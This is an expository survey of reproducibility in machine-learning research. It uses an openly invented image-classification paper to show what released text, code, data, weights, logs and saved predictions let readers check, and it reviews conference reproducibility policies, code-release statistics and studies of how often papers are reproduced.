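Hicsonmez and colleagues acknowledge, however, that authors could forge saved outputs, and once the company has retired the model, nobody can check them by asking it the same questions again. The outputs are also useful only if the authors save them from the start. Sarkar began saving the models' full answers partway through the study, so one of the eight models is missing from the analysis of how the answers differed.

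## What a reader can check at each level

An invented paper can illustrate what readers can check with each kind of release. In it, researchers present a new method for sorting images into ten classes. They train it on 50,000 images, test it on another 10,000 and report an accuracy of 94.0%. An older method, the baseline, gets 93.5% when they train and test it on the same images, so they conclude that the new method is better.

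They do not know that 600 of the test images are also in the training set. These duplicates are harder than average, but the new method gets all 600 right because it has memorized its training images more thoroughly than the baseline has.

| Test images | New method | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 9,400 right (94.0%) | 9,350 right (93.5%) |
| The 600 duplicates | 600 right (100%) | 540 right (90.0%) |
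| The other 9,400 | 8,800 right (93.6%) | 8,810 right (93.7%) |

The authors want to know how well the methods do on images they have never seen, and on those the baseline is slightly ahead.

### From the text alone to saved predictions

A reader who has only the text can first check whether the reported scores are possible. Suppose a medical test set has 100 sick and 900 healthy patients, and a program classifies 90% of the sick and 95% of the healthy correctly. Its overall accuracy must be 94.5%, so a paper that reports 96% contains a mistake or misdescribes the test. *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (2023) presents such checks for programs that choose between two classes, and *mlscorecheck* (2023) describes a software package that applies them to various experimental setups. The package's developers had already used similar checks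 to find systematic flaws affecting more than 100 papers on tracing blood vessels in images of the retina. These checks would not find the duplicates, because 94.0% is a possible score.

The reader can also reimplement both methods and test them on new images. If the new method performed better again, the conclusion would hold beyond the original code and data. Here the two methods would probably tie. A tie would be the correct result, but it would look like a failed reproduction, which could have many other causes.

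If the authors also release the data, the reader can find the duplicates in minutes with a short program that computes a fingerprint of each file and lists the test images whose fingerprints also occur in the training set. This finds only identical files, so the reader has to compare the image contents to find resized copies. Semmelrock and colleagues count duplicates across the two sets as a form of data leakage.

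A reader who finds the duplicates still can't tell how they affected the scores. The new method got 9,400 images right, and up to 600 of those could be duplicates, so its accuracy on the other images is between 93.6% and 100%. The same calculation gives 93.1% to 99.5% for the baseline, so either method could be more accurate on those images.

A reader who has only the text and data must reimplement both methods to settle the question. Without looking for duplicates, the reader might well get 94.0% again. That match would make a bug in the original code an unlikely explanation for the score, but the new program would have trained on the same 600 images. A mismatch could come from an error in either program, a detail missing from the text, chance, or a change in the data. If the dataset's maintainers have deleted the duplicates from the test set since the paper appeared, a correct reimplementation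 would score about 93.6%, and the reader might mistake that score for a failure. The reader could detect the deletion by counting the test images.

A reader who has the code but not the data can see what the authors did, even if nobody else can repeat it. Hicsonmez and colleagues list faults that a paper's text can hide, such as stopping training when the test score peaks, leaving difficult examples out of the test, or training on the test images without their labels. In the invented paper, the reader would find no step that removes duplicates, but could not tell from the code whether the data contained any.

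The reader could also run the code on other images. If the new method performed better there, it would be useful on more than the paper's data. A worse result could mean that the original result was wrong, or only that the paper's settings do not suit the other images.

With text, code and data, the reader can rerun the experiment. The invented paper uses a fixed random seed, and the rerun returns exactly 94.0% and 93.5%. The match confirms that these files produce the published scores, but it does not expose the duplicates, since the rerun includes them too.

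A reader who has found the duplicates in the data can delete them from the test set, run the same code again and get corrected scores of 93.6% and 93.7%. The reader can correct both scores only if the release includes code for the baseline, which Semmelrock and colleagues recommend. Without that code, the reader can correct only one score and can't redo the comparison.

A mismatch in a rerun has fewer possible causes than one in a reimplementation, because the reader hasn't written new code. The reader may have used different libraries, hardware or seeds, or the authors may have released different files from the ones they used. According to Hicsonmez and colleagues, authors sometimes raise a score by combining several models, or several altered versions of each test image, and leave that step out of the public code.

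If the computing environment is also available, a reader can rule out library versions as the cause of a different result, but not hardware. *mlr3torch* (2026), which presents a deep-learning package for R, reports that its results could be repeated exactly, apart from timings, by using one Docker image on one machine. On other machines, the same image could give different results whenever the experiment trained a neural network, because the underlying library uses different routines for different processors.

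A saved environment can also preserve a fault. *Silent Failures Beyond the 32-Bit Index Range* (2026) documents multiplications of very large matrices that fail without warning on Apple hardware in PyTorch, a popular deep-learning library. Whether they fail depends on the size of the matrices, their layout in memory and the library version, not on chance. If a paper's environment contained a fault like this, a rerun inside it would match the published number every time, and a reader who got a different number with a newer version of the library might have the correct one.

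With the weights, inference code and test images, the reader can run both models and get 94.0% and 93.5% without retraining. A mismatch would suggest the wrong weights file, different image preparation, or a changed test set. The reader cannot find the duplicates without the training images. The gap might disappear when the models are tested on new images, which would be grounds for suspicion but would not identify the cause.

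Saved predictions take up much less space than weights. For the invented paper, they are two lists of 10,000 labels. Recounting the correct answers would expose a mistake in the evaluation script or the results table. If the data is also available, a reader can correct the scores without code, weights or training. The reader removes the 600 duplicates from both lists and counts the remaining correct answers, which gives 8,800 for the new method and 8,810 for the baseline.

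The lists also show how often the two methods disagree, which helps in deciding whether a gap is more than luck. Suppose that on the 9,400 other images, only the new method is right in 205 cases and only the baseline in 215. The new method is also the only one to get 60 of the duplicates right, so over the whole test set the counts are 265 and 215. If the methods were equally good, the difference between the two counts would have a standard deviation of roughly the square root of their sum:

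$$\sqrt{265 + 215} \approx 22, \qquad \sqrt{205 + 215} \approx 20$$

The new method's published lead of 50 images is more than twice 22, so it would pass the usual test for statistical significance. The baseline's corrected lead of 10 images is half of 20, so it would not pass. The correction therefore removes the evidence that the new method is better, but it doesn't show that the baseline is better.

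A training log is the record a program writes during training. A reader can use it to check whether training went as the paper describes, but it seldom includes individual images.

| What the authors release | Main checks | What a match supports | What a mismatch could mean | The invented paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | Whether the scores are possible; reimplementation on new data | The conclusion holds for other code and data, if a reimplementation succeeds | Error in the paper or the new code, missing detail, different data, chance | Scores are possible; a tie on new images is hard to interpret |
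| Text and data | Inspecting the data; reimplementation on the same data | The score does not depend on the authors' code | Error in the paper or the new code, missing detail, changed data, chance | Reader finds the duplicates but not their effect |
| Text and code | Reading the code; running it on other data | The code fits the description, and the method works elsewhere | Error in the paper, settings that do not suit other data, chance | Reader sees no step that removes duplicates |
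| Text, code and data | Rerun, with or without changes | These files produce the published score | Different libraries, hardware or seed; wrong or missing files | Rerun returns 94.0%; reader can find the duplicates and correct the scores |
| The same with environment | Rerun with the authors' software | The same, in the authors' own software | Different hardware or seed; wrong or missing files | As above |
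| Weights, inference code and test data | Scoring the finished model | This model gets this score on these images | Wrong weights, different preparation of the images, changed test set, rounding | Returns 94.0%; duplicates stay hidden without the training images |
| Logs | Comparing the training record with the text | The record fits the description | Error in the paper, or logs from another run | Nothing unusual |
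| Saved predictions and correct labels | Recounting the score | These predictions give the published score | Error in the script or table, wrong file, changed labels | Returns 94.0%; with the training images, reader can correct both scores |

### Why numbers differ when everything is shared

Many honest reruns do not exactly reproduce the published number, even when the authors have released everything. The most familiar cause is the random seed. In *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, Coakley and Gundersen (2026) trained a range of models 100 times each, changing only the seed. In one experiment, similar to the one in the invented paper, a 110-layer image classifier tested on 10,000 images had an average accuracy of 93.56%, with a standard deviation of 0.17 percentage points. Its best and worst runs were 1.03 points apart, about twice the improvement the invented paper reports. For a 56-layer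 version, they were 3.19 points apart.

Fixing the seed helps only if the program uses the random numbers in the same order. If someone adds a line that shuffles a list before the program sets the network's starting weights, the weights will come from a later part of the sequence. *RecourseBench* lists this, along with hardware and library versions, among the obstacles to repeating published results exactly.

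Hardware and library versions matter largely because of rounding. A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, a compact number format common in language models. The next number after 1 that BF16 can represent is about 1.0078. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, which is more than half the gap, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the sum rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 gives 1 again.

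A graphics chip splits a long sum into parts, adds them at the same time and then combines the results. Software libraries choose the routine that should be fastest on a particular chip, and different routines combine the parts in different orders, which can change how the total is rounded. These differences are tiny, but training can magnify them. Summers and Dinneen, whose work Coakley and Gundersen review, found that changing a single weight by the smallest amount the computer could represent was enough to substantially change a model's performance.

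Language models have the same problem even after training, because they write one token at a time. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and every later token depends on that choice. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran three models on four sets of problems, using three types of Nvidia chip. They kept the weights, prompts and software the same, and the models always took the most probable token, so there was no deliberate randomness. Depending on the test, the text differed between at least two of the chips for 31% to 100% of the problems.

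Researchers can largely prevent this variation by giving up some speed or memory. Yuan and colleagues almost eliminated the variation in accuracy by using FP32, a number format with more digits. Cooper and colleagues used FP32 and also made the main calculations add numbers in the same order on every chip. The models then produced identical text in 11 of the 12 tests, and only one problem differed in the other test.

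A rerun can produce different text and still get a similar score. When a small language model ran on two related graphics chips in *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), about 58% of its outputs differed, but its accuracy differed by at most one percentage point, and all nine conclusions that the researchers rechecked stayed the same. Yuan and colleagues found larger effects when they varied the type of chip, the number of chips and how many problems the model processed at once. Across 12 such configurations, the standard deviation of one small reasoning model's accuracy was 9.15 points on a mathematics contest with 30 problems and 1.04 points on a test with 500.

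Differences in results between chips can have simpler causes than rounding, and these are worth ruling out first. Cooper and colleagues noticed that the standard template for one of their models, Llama 3.2, inserts the date into every prompt. If the tests ran past midnight, the chips received different prompts, and up to 37.6% of the results differed in cases where the outputs would otherwise have matched.

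### What counts as the same result

The strictest standard is identical output, which Gundersen calls outcome reproducibility. It is useful for detecting changed files, but a sound experiment can fail it because of a new graphics chip. Most people who rerun a paper instead accept a score within a tolerance they have to choose. Salunkhe and colleagues set the tolerance for each paper before any AI agent tries to reproduce it, so nobody can adjust it to fit the result.

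The variation between seeds offers a basis for choosing the tolerance. If single runs have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the authors report an average of $n$ runs and the reader averages $m$, then the two averages should usually differ by no more than about

$$2\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{m}}$$

With the 0.17 points that Coakley and Gundersen measured, this allows a difference of up to 0.48 points for one run each and 0.15 for ten runs each. If the invented paper had not used a fixed seed, a single rerun at 93.6% would have been compatible with its 94.0%.

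The paper's whole claim depends on a gap of 0.5 points between the two methods. A reader who allows a difference of 0.48 could accept a new score of 93.55%, which is barely above the baseline. When a paper compares two methods, it makes more sense to run both several times and check whether the gap reappears. Here it probably would, because the duplicates are in the data regardless of the seed.

Coakley and Gundersen want researchers to reproduce the whole distribution of scores instead of a single number or average. This could matter in forecasting, where 59 of their 94 sets of 100 runs departed from the bell curve, and models produced nearly three times as many unusually bad runs as image classifiers. An average hides those runs, and the tolerance formula becomes less reliable when the scores are so uneven. But their study took 18,600 training runs, and few readers could train a large model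 even ten times.

Models with similar overall accuracy can also differ within individual classes. Pham and colleagues, cited by Coakley and Gundersen, found that differences in hardware and software alone could change overall accuracy by up to 2.9% and accuracy for a single class by up to 52.4%. Someone who plans to use a model mainly on one kind of image should compare the scores for that class, even if the overall scores match.

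### Checking logs and predictions without the code

Hicsonmez and colleagues want conferences to check the saved outputs behind a paper's main experiments, whether or not its authors release their code, and to check the training logs as well. The process would work as follows:

1. Authors submit the logs, the output files and the evaluation code for their main experiments along with the paper.
2. Reviewers compare the logs with the paper.
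3. One or more reviewers read the evaluation code, run it on the output files and compare the scores with the published ones.
4. The area chair, who oversees the paper's reviews, summarizes the findings, and the conference's program chairs give the paper a rating.
5. If the conference accepts the paper, it publishes the rating and the submitted material.

The logs can be rated consistent with the paper, inconclusive or inconsistent. The recomputed scores can be similar enough, questionably different or definitely different. If the authors submit nothing, the rating is "unavailable". They can ask for an exemption if, for example, the paper is theoretical or the data are private. A conference could start with the logs and add the scores once reviewers are used to the process.

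The logs would include the size of the dataset and the model, the training settings, the model's error during training and the final scores. Reviewers can check these figures against each other. In the invented paper, 50,000 training images in batches of 100 should take 500 steps per epoch. If the log showed 600 steps, the model would have trained on 60,000 images, and a reviewer might suspect that the authors had added the 10,000 test images. The real log would show 500 steps and would not reveal the duplicates, because they are already among the 50,000 images.

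To check the scores, a reviewer makes sure that the authors have not left out difficult examples or altered the correct answers, then runs the script, ideally in a browser so there is nothing to install. In the trial with five reviewers, the short script took about five minutes. It had 35 lines, fewer than half of which needed any thought, and used only public libraries. The long script took up to an hour and contained a custom metric. Hicsonmez and colleagues expect most papers to take under an hour in total, and suggest assigning only one reviewer to limit the work.

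That seems reasonable, but the trial measured only how long reviewers took, not whether they would notice a mistake. A reviewer can confirm in five minutes that a script prints 94.0%, but spotting a subtle error in a custom metric might take much longer than the hour the long script required.

Salunkhe and colleagues offer some evidence that a language model could do part of this work. They had a model grade AI agents' attempts to reproduce papers. It read the logs and, where necessary, recomputed scores from saved outputs, but it did not rerun any experiments. Three people graded 396 of the attempts without seeing the model's grades. The model's decisions about which results the agents had reproduced agreed with theirs well but not perfectly, with an F1 score of 0.82. However, the model could read a transcript of each agent's work, which gave it an advantage over a conference reviewer, who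 depends on what authors choose to submit.

The invented paper would receive the best rating on both checks, because its logs are in order and its script returns 94.0% and 93.5%. Hicsonmez and colleagues acknowledge that their process cannot catch every form of data leakage. It can also miss a program that recognizes each test example by its file name or number and looks up the answer. Forged logs and outputs could get through too, though Hicsonmez and colleagues argue that they would be hard to explain as inattention if discovered.

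Publishing the output files would still help with the duplicates. Reviewers would have no reason to compare the test images with the training images, but someone who used the dataset years later might find the 600 copies. That person could then correct both scores from the published predictions, even without the code.

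## How levels are awarded and how many papers reach them

Most papers never receive an official level on any of these scales. Authors may fill in a checklist, a journal or conference may award a badge, and other researchers may classify the paper years later. Some assessors only read the checklist answers or look for a link to code or data, while a few run the code and compare its output with the published results.

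Gundersen and colleagues classified 30 highly cited papers before trying to reproduce them. They first looked for a link to code in each paper. If they found none, they searched Google for the title, then for the title with the word "github", and then checked the main authors' web pages. They counted code as original only if it came with a statement that it was part of the study or if one of the study's authors maintained it. A paper with open data became R4 in the 2021 numbering (text, code and data) if they found code for its method that covered at least one experiment. In five cases, authors had shared code for the method but not for the experiments, so readers of an R4 paper could still have to write code themselves.

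### Badges from ACM and JAIR

ACM offers five badges that a conference or journal can attach to a paper:

- **Artifacts Available:** the authors have put their artifacts in a public archive that plans to keep them permanently. Nobody has to run them.
- **Artifacts Evaluated, Functional:** reviewers have found the artifacts documented, complete, relevant to the paper and able to run.
- **Artifacts Evaluated, Reusable:** the artifacts are also good enough for other people to build on.
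- **Results Reproduced:** other people have obtained the main results, using at least some of the authors' artifacts.
- **Results Replicated:** other people have obtained the main results without the authors' artifacts.

Only the Available badge requires the files to be public. Authors can earn the Functional badge while sharing their artifacts only with the reviewers, and a paper whose authors released nothing could still earn Results Replicated. The five badges therefore do not form a single scale. For the two results badges, ACM expects the numbers to agree within a tolerance that suits the type of experiment, not to be identical.

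Conferences usually award these badges after they have accepted a paper, so a paper with a poor artifact can miss the badge and still be published. ASPLOS, a computer-systems conference where artifact evaluation is voluntary, allowed about a month for it in one round in 2026. Its *Artifact Evaluation* page gave authors until August 13 to submit their artifacts, and gave evaluators until August 23 to check that the artifacts install and start and until September 14 to finish. The International Conference on Pattern Recognition has separate reviewers for its reproducibility badge, and Hicsonmez and colleagues think the burden of reading code is probably the reason.

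The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* (JAIR) has adopted four mechanisms, which Hicsonmez and colleagues summarize:

1. Authors complete a reproducibility checklist.
2. They write a structured abstract, which presents the paper's main components in a more organized form.
3. The journal awards badges to papers with open data, open code, both, or an independent reproduction.
4. The journal publishes reproducibility reports, in which researchers present a public implementation of an earlier JAIR paper and test whether its results hold.

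Authors can complete the checklist and the abstract without anyone opening a file. Only a reproduction or a report requires somebody to run an experiment and compare the results. The reports cover papers JAIR has already accepted, so they cannot affect that decision.

### Checklists and code policies in 2026

The large machine-learning conferences rely mainly on self-reporting by authors. NeurIPS 2026 requires a checklist and rejects any paper without it before review. Authors answer each question with "yes", "no" or "N/A" and justify the answer in a sentence or two. Reviewers treat the answers as one factor in their evaluation, and NeurIPS publishes the final checklist with the paper.

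Two of the NeurIPS questions are about reproducibility. One asks whether the paper discloses everything needed to reproduce its main results, whether or not the code and data are provided, and authors who answer "no" can expect reviewers to hold it against them. The other asks whether the code and data are open, and "no" is acceptable. On paper, then, NeurIPS treats a vague description as a worse fault than missing code. But it is flexible about how results can be made reproducible, and accepts access to a hosted model as one option, even though the company may later retire the model.

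NeurIPS lets authors upload their code in a ZIP file of up to 100 MB. Under its code guidelines, the file should include the training and evaluation code and a list of software dependencies, and the code should ideally run as submitted. In its *Main Track Handbook*, NeurIPS (2026) tells reviewers that they may read these supplementary files but do not have to. Its criteria for judging papers cover quality, clarity, significance and originality, and do not include running the code.

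NeurIPS has stricter rules for its Evaluations and Datasets track, which covers papers on how to test AI systems and on new data. If a paper's main contribution is something that other people will run, such as a testing toolkit, the authors must release the code when they submit. NeurIPS asks reviewers to check that the link works and that the code is documented and can run, preferably by testing it on an isolated machine in case it is malicious. For a toolkit, the rule is "No code = reject unless a convincing justification is provided". More analytical papers can be submitted without code, but the authors must explain why, and reviewers decide whether they can still assess the claims.

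The track's organizers also use software to check whether a new dataset's download address works and whether the authors have supplied a description of the data in a standard format. Before review, the organizers rejected papers that clearly lacked this description. Reviewers then judge whether the description is adequate. The instructions don't require them to compare the code's output with the numbers in the paper.

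ICML encourages authors to submit code and promises to take "easy availability of code" into account in its decisions, but reviewers may ignore all supplementary files. Under the ICML rating scale, a paper should have good to excellent reproducibility to earn an "accept", and "inadequate reproducibility" is one possible reason for a "reject". Missing code could therefore hurt a paper more at ICML than in the main track at NeurIPS, if reviewers choose to look for it.

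AAAI also has a *Reproducibility Checklist*, which for the 2025 conference accompanied a code deadline four days after the paper deadline. The *AAAI-26 Reproduction Checklist Template*, an unofficial copy of the next year's form, tells authors to answer "yes" if the relevant information is in the paper or its technical appendix. In the 2023 version, AAAI asked authors whether they would make any new datasets public when the paper appeared. Reviewers cannot check whether authors keep this promise, because they finish reviewing before the paper is published.

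IJCAI expects authors to describe an algorithm well enough for others to reimplement it, but does not strictly require code or data. Hicsonmez and colleagues found some stricter policies outside the main machine-learning conferences. VLDB, a database conference, requires authors to submit code. ASIACCS, a security conference, also requires it unless authors have a valid reason not to submit it, but in 2026 the conference had no process for evaluating the code.

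| Process | Does anyone open the authors' files? | Does anyone run code? | Does anyone compare results? | Can it affect acceptance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACM Available | Only to confirm the release | No | No | Not usually |
| ACM Functional or Reusable | Yes | Yes | Not required | Not usually |
| ACM Results Reproduced | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not usually |
| ACM Results Replicated | No | Yes, new code | Yes | Not usually |
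| JAIR checklist and structured abstract | Not required | Not required | Not required | Possibly, through the reviewers' judgment |
| JAIR reproducibility report | Not necessarily | Yes | Yes | No |
| NeurIPS main track | Optional | Optional | Optional | Yes, but seldom for missing code alone |
| NeurIPS Evaluations and Datasets, for toolkits | Yes | Yes | Not required | Yes |
| ICML | Optional | Optional | Optional | Yes |
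| AAAI checklist | Not required | Not required | Not required | Possibly, through the reviewers' judgment |

Processes that compare results generally start after a paper is accepted. STAI-X, a 2026 conference, checks whether each accepted paper's code and data reproduce the figures and tables in its main text. NeurIPS made the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge an official track of its 2026 conference. Joelle Pineau started the challenge in 2018 as "a small community experiment", according to NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* announcement. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* invites both studies that confirm earlier results and studies that fail to, but the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* must have accepted them first.

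Volunteers can reach only some of the literature this way. In 2019, the challenge covered 173 of the 1,427 accepted NeurIPS papers. AI agents may allow a much larger effort. Hugging Face's two-and-a-half-week *Reproducing ICML 2026* project invited people to run coding agents on the conference's papers and publish the logs, which an automated judge then checked. It offered the first 750 participants $20 each in computing credit. Salunkhe and colleagues price an hour on an H100 chip at $2, so the credit would buy about ten hours, far less than many papers need.

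### How many papers release code and weights

In 2017, Tatman and colleagues found that 259 of 679 papers (38%) had links to code on the website of NeurIPS, then called NIPS. Far fewer supplied an environment in which to run the code.

Hicsonmez and colleagues made a much larger count. They downloaded 55,377 papers accepted between 2021 and 2025 by five leading conferences in computer vision (CVPR and ICCV) and machine learning (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS). A program extracted the web addresses from each paper, and a language model picked the one most likely to lead to the authors' code. If the repository at that address could be copied, the language model checked its files for training code, testing code and weights. The researchers refined their instructions to the model until its answers matched a person's on 100 papers. The remaining errors slightly overstated how much authors had released.

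The percentages below are their counts divided by the number of accepted papers. ICCV takes place every other year, so its earlier figures are for 2023.

| Conference | Training or test code, 2024 | Training or test code, 2025 | Training code, 2024 | Training code, 2025 | Weights, 2024 | Weights, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVPR | 46.2% | 44.1% | 43.2% | 38.7% | 29.2% | 26.0% |
| ICCV | 47.9% (2023) | 41.0% | 46.0% (2023) | 35.0% | 30.0% (2023) | 25.4% |
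| ICLR | 52.2% | 51.3% | 48.6% | 45.2% | 21.6% | 21.9% |
| ICML | 43.7% | 44.5% | 40.2% | 39.4% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| NeurIPS | 50.9% | 49.3% | 47.1% | 36.4% | 21.0% | 16.7% |

Over the longer period, the share of papers with training or test code grew at four of the five conferences and ended slightly lower at ICCV. In 2021, it was 31% at ICML, 38% at NeurIPS, 39% at CVPR, 42% at ICCV and 48% at ICLR.

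Hicsonmez and colleagues report a marked decline in 2025 at all five conferences, but their figures for training or test code rise slightly at ICML and barely fall at ICLR. The decline is clearer for training code alone, which became less common at every conference. The release of weights became less common at three conferences and hardly changed at the other two. Hicsonmez and colleagues considered whether a shift toward theoretical papers, which often need no code, explained the decline, but found that the share of such papers was shrinking.

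A simpler possible explanation for the decline is that some authors had not uploaded their code yet. Hicsonmez and colleagues collected citation counts in January 2026 and probably checked the repositories at about the same time, roughly a month after NeurIPS 2025 and three months after ICCV 2025. Training code availability fell by about 11 percentage points at both conferences, but by less than 5 at CVPR, ICLR and ICML, which had taken place between April and July. (The ICCV comparison also spans two years instead of one.) Slow uploading would produce this pattern, so part of the decline may disappear if someone repeats the count later.

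Salunkhe and colleagues classified papers from NeurIPS 2025 while building the RECLAIM benchmark. Of the 687 papers their classifier fully verified, 33% were in the Run tier (code, data and weights), 44% in Retrain (code and data only) and 13% in Reimplement (no code, but public datasets). Another 5% depended on artifacts the classifier could not reach, and the remaining 5% were not empirical. These percentages come from the classifier alone, although people later checked the papers that were candidates for the benchmark.

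### Why the counts disagree

Adding the Run and Retrain tiers gives a total of 77% of papers with code, while Hicsonmez and colleagues found 49% at the same conference in the same year. Salunkhe and colleagues cite a far lower figure from *Paper2Code* by Seo and colleagues, which reported that 19.5% of papers at three 2024 conferences linked to a GitHub repository.

| Count | Where the researchers looked | Which papers | Share with code |
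|---|---|---|---|
| Seo and colleagues | The abstract on arXiv, a free online archive of papers | Accepted papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, 2024 | 19.5% |
| Hicsonmez and colleagues | The whole paper and its text appendices, then the repository | Accepted papers at five conferences, 2021–2025 | 40–50% in most cases |
| Salunkhe and colleagues | The whole paper and the supplementary files | 687 verified papers from NeurIPS 2025, all of them on arXiv | 77% |

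The first two counts differ mostly because the researchers looked in different places. At the three conferences that Seo and colleagues studied, Hicsonmez and colleagues found code for 4,405 of 8,967 papers in 2024, or 49%. Many authors evidently put the link in the body of the paper rather than the abstract.

The supplementary files explain some of the remaining gap. An author may upload code as a ZIP file for the reviewers and never create a public repository. The conference's review website can then publish the ZIP file along with the paper. Salunkhe and colleagues would find that file, but Hicsonmez and colleagues would miss it because they followed web addresses printed in the papers.

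The two groups also studied different papers. NeurIPS accepted 5,290 papers, and Salunkhe and colleagues drew their sample of 1,000 from the 3,414 they could match to a copy on arXiv. Authors who post their papers publicly may well be more willing to post their code.

The papers that the classifier did not fully verify matter more. There were 313 of them in the sample of 1,000, and the 77% leaves them out. The number of verified papers with code and data is about

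$$0.77 \times 687 \approx 529$$

The share of the whole sample that released code and data would be 53% (529 of 1,000) if none of the other 313 papers had done so, and 84% (842 of 1,000) if all of them had. The lower figure is close to the 49% that Hicsonmez and colleagues found. A classifier might fail to verify a paper because of a broken link, for example, and if that happened often, the true share would be nearer to 53%.

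The same problem affects the counts of weights. Hicsonmez and colleagues found weights for 17% of NeurIPS papers in 2025, compared with 33% in RECLAIM. The problem cannot explain the whole difference, because RECLAIM's share would still be 23% if none of the 313 unverified papers had released weights. The two groups may also have defined weights differently. Hicsonmez and colleagues counted only weights for the method that the paper proposed, so a paper that used another organization's model unchanged would not qualify.

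Theoretical papers are another source of disagreement. Coakley and colleagues counted only empirical papers when they reported that 69% had open code for 2024. Hicsonmez and colleagues counted every accepted paper, so papers consisting entirely of proofs lowered their percentage even though they had no code to release.

### Dead links and "code coming soon"

A link in a paper does not guarantee that there is any code behind it. The counts that Hicsonmez and colleagues made for ICML 2025 show how much the answer depends on when an assessor stops checking:

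| Stage of checking | Papers | Share of the 3,339 accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The language model found a likely link to code | 2,734 | 82% |
| They could copy the repository | 1,947 | 58% |
| The repository had training or test code | 1,485 | 44% |
| The repository had weights | 532 | 16% |

Counting links alone would have given 82%, almost twice the share of papers with code. Some of the 787 failed links had never led to the authors' code, because the language model had mistakenly picked out a tool or another website. But Hicsonmez and colleagues say that in most cases the address in the paper did not work.

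The failures at NeurIPS, which rose from 858 links in 2024 to 2,067 in 2025, are harder to interpret. The checklist probably caused some of them, because NeurIPS includes it in the published paper and its instructions contain web addresses that the language model could have mistaken for links to code. The number of NeurIPS papers with no web address fell from 684 in 2023 to two in 2024, and authors are unlikely to have changed their habits that much in a year.

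Many of the working links led to a repository without code for the experiments. Hicsonmez and colleagues copied 10,478 repositories from the five conferences in 2025 and found neither training nor test code in 2,046 of them, about a fifth. Some contained only a short introductory file. Hicsonmez and colleagues also write that it is easy to find repositories from these conferences that still promise "code coming soon" after a year or more.

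Authors can benefit from promising to release code even if they never do, since reviewers sometimes give a paper credit for the promise and nobody has the job of checking later. An assessor who looks only for a link would then place the paper a level too high. On Peng's spectrum, for example, a paper with an empty repository belongs with those that have no code, even if a release is announced in its abstract.

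Hicsonmez and colleagues propose a modest remedy, separate from their plan for checking logs and scores. Authors who want to list their software would provide a link by the deadline for the final version of the paper. Before the conference opened, a reviewer would confirm that the repository contained the expected software, without judging whether the code was complete, and the conference would then show the link on its website. This should take little effort, because software could do most of the checking, as it did in the Hicsonmez study, and people would look only at the failures. The check would stop empty repositories from passing as released code, although authors could still pass it with a fragment of their code.

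A link can also break after it passes a check at publication. ICML makes authors responsible for providing an archival link if the final version of their paper refers to code. NeurIPS asks authors in its reproducibility track to store their code in the Software Heritage Archive, which gives it a permanent identifier.

### Papers with code are cited more often

Hicsonmez and colleagues collected citation counts for all the papers in their study. Those with public code had, on average, more than twice as many citations as those without, which may give authors a selfish reason to release their code.

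Code could plausibly cause some of the difference. Researchers can more easily compare a new method with an old one if the old one has a working program, and they normally cite the paper when they do. Others build directly on the code. At NeurIPS in 2025, 758 of the repositories that Hicsonmez and colleagues examined acknowledged an earlier repository. However, the most frequently acknowledged 20% of repositories received 81.5% of all acknowledgements.

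But the comparison cannot show how much of the difference is due to the code, and Hicsonmez and colleagues describe it as a correlation. Papers with and without code also differ in other ways that affect citations. The subject of a paper could be enough to produce the whole gap, as an example with invented numbers demonstrates:

| Type of paper | With code | Without code | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
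| Theoretical | 20 | 80 | 10 |
| Empirical | 80 | 20 | 40 |

Here, releasing code has no effect, because every theoretical paper gets 10 citations and every empirical paper gets 40, with or without code. The averages still differ:

$$\text{with code: } \frac{20 \times 10 + 80 \times 40}{100} = 34, \qquad \text{without code: } \frac{80 \times 10 + 20 \times 40}{100} = 16$$

The papers with code get more than twice as many citations only because more of them are empirical.

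Other differences could work in the same way. A large, well-known laboratory may have engineers who can prepare a release, and its papers would attract attention anyway. Authors may take more care with the code for their best work. A paper from 2021 has also had more time than one from 2025 to collect citations, and its authors have had more time to upload their code. Popularity can also lead to a release, when so many readers ask for the code that the authors finally share it.

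Researchers could get closer to an answer by comparing papers on the same subject, from the same year and from similar groups, or by tracking how a paper's citations change when its authors release code after publication.

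## Whether papers that release more are reproduced more often

Availability-based schemes assume that a paper's results are easier to reproduce when its authors release more. To test this, researchers have to try to reproduce many papers and compare the success rates of those that came with more files and those with fewer. Two studies did this by hand and seem to disagree. Raff found no clear benefit from released code, while Gundersen and colleagues found a very large one. More recent projects use AI agents, which can attempt hundreds or even thousands of papers.

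### 255 papers without the authors' code

Raff spent several years writing a machine-learning library and kept notes on the papers behind it. The study covers 255 papers, published between 1984 and 2017, that each proposed a new method. Raff wrote the code for every attempt without looking at the authors' code, so all were reimplementations.

A paper counted as reproduced if Raff's code confirmed at least 75% of its claims. The standard for a claim depended on its type. If a paper reported that a method was 700 times faster, a speedup of 300 times was close enough. If a method outperformed others on most tasks, Raff's version had to reproduce at least 90% of those rankings. As a last resort, Raff accepted numbers within 10% of the published ones. Raff reproduced 162 papers (63.5%) by these standards.

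| Feature of the paper | Successes with it | Successes without it | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors released code | 92 of 136 (68%) | 70 of 119 (59%) | 0.184 or 0.213 |
| At least one public dataset | 138 of 213 (65%) | 24 of 41 (59%) | 0.558 |
| Hyperparameters specified in full | 138 of 192 (72%) | 21 of 55 (38%) | below 0.001 |
| Authors replied to questions | 22 of 26 (85%) | 1 of 24 (4%) | below 0.001 |

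The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the feature had nothing to do with success, and researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. Raff's main table gives 0.213 for released code and the appendix gives 0.184, neither of which is significant. The counts give the appendix value.

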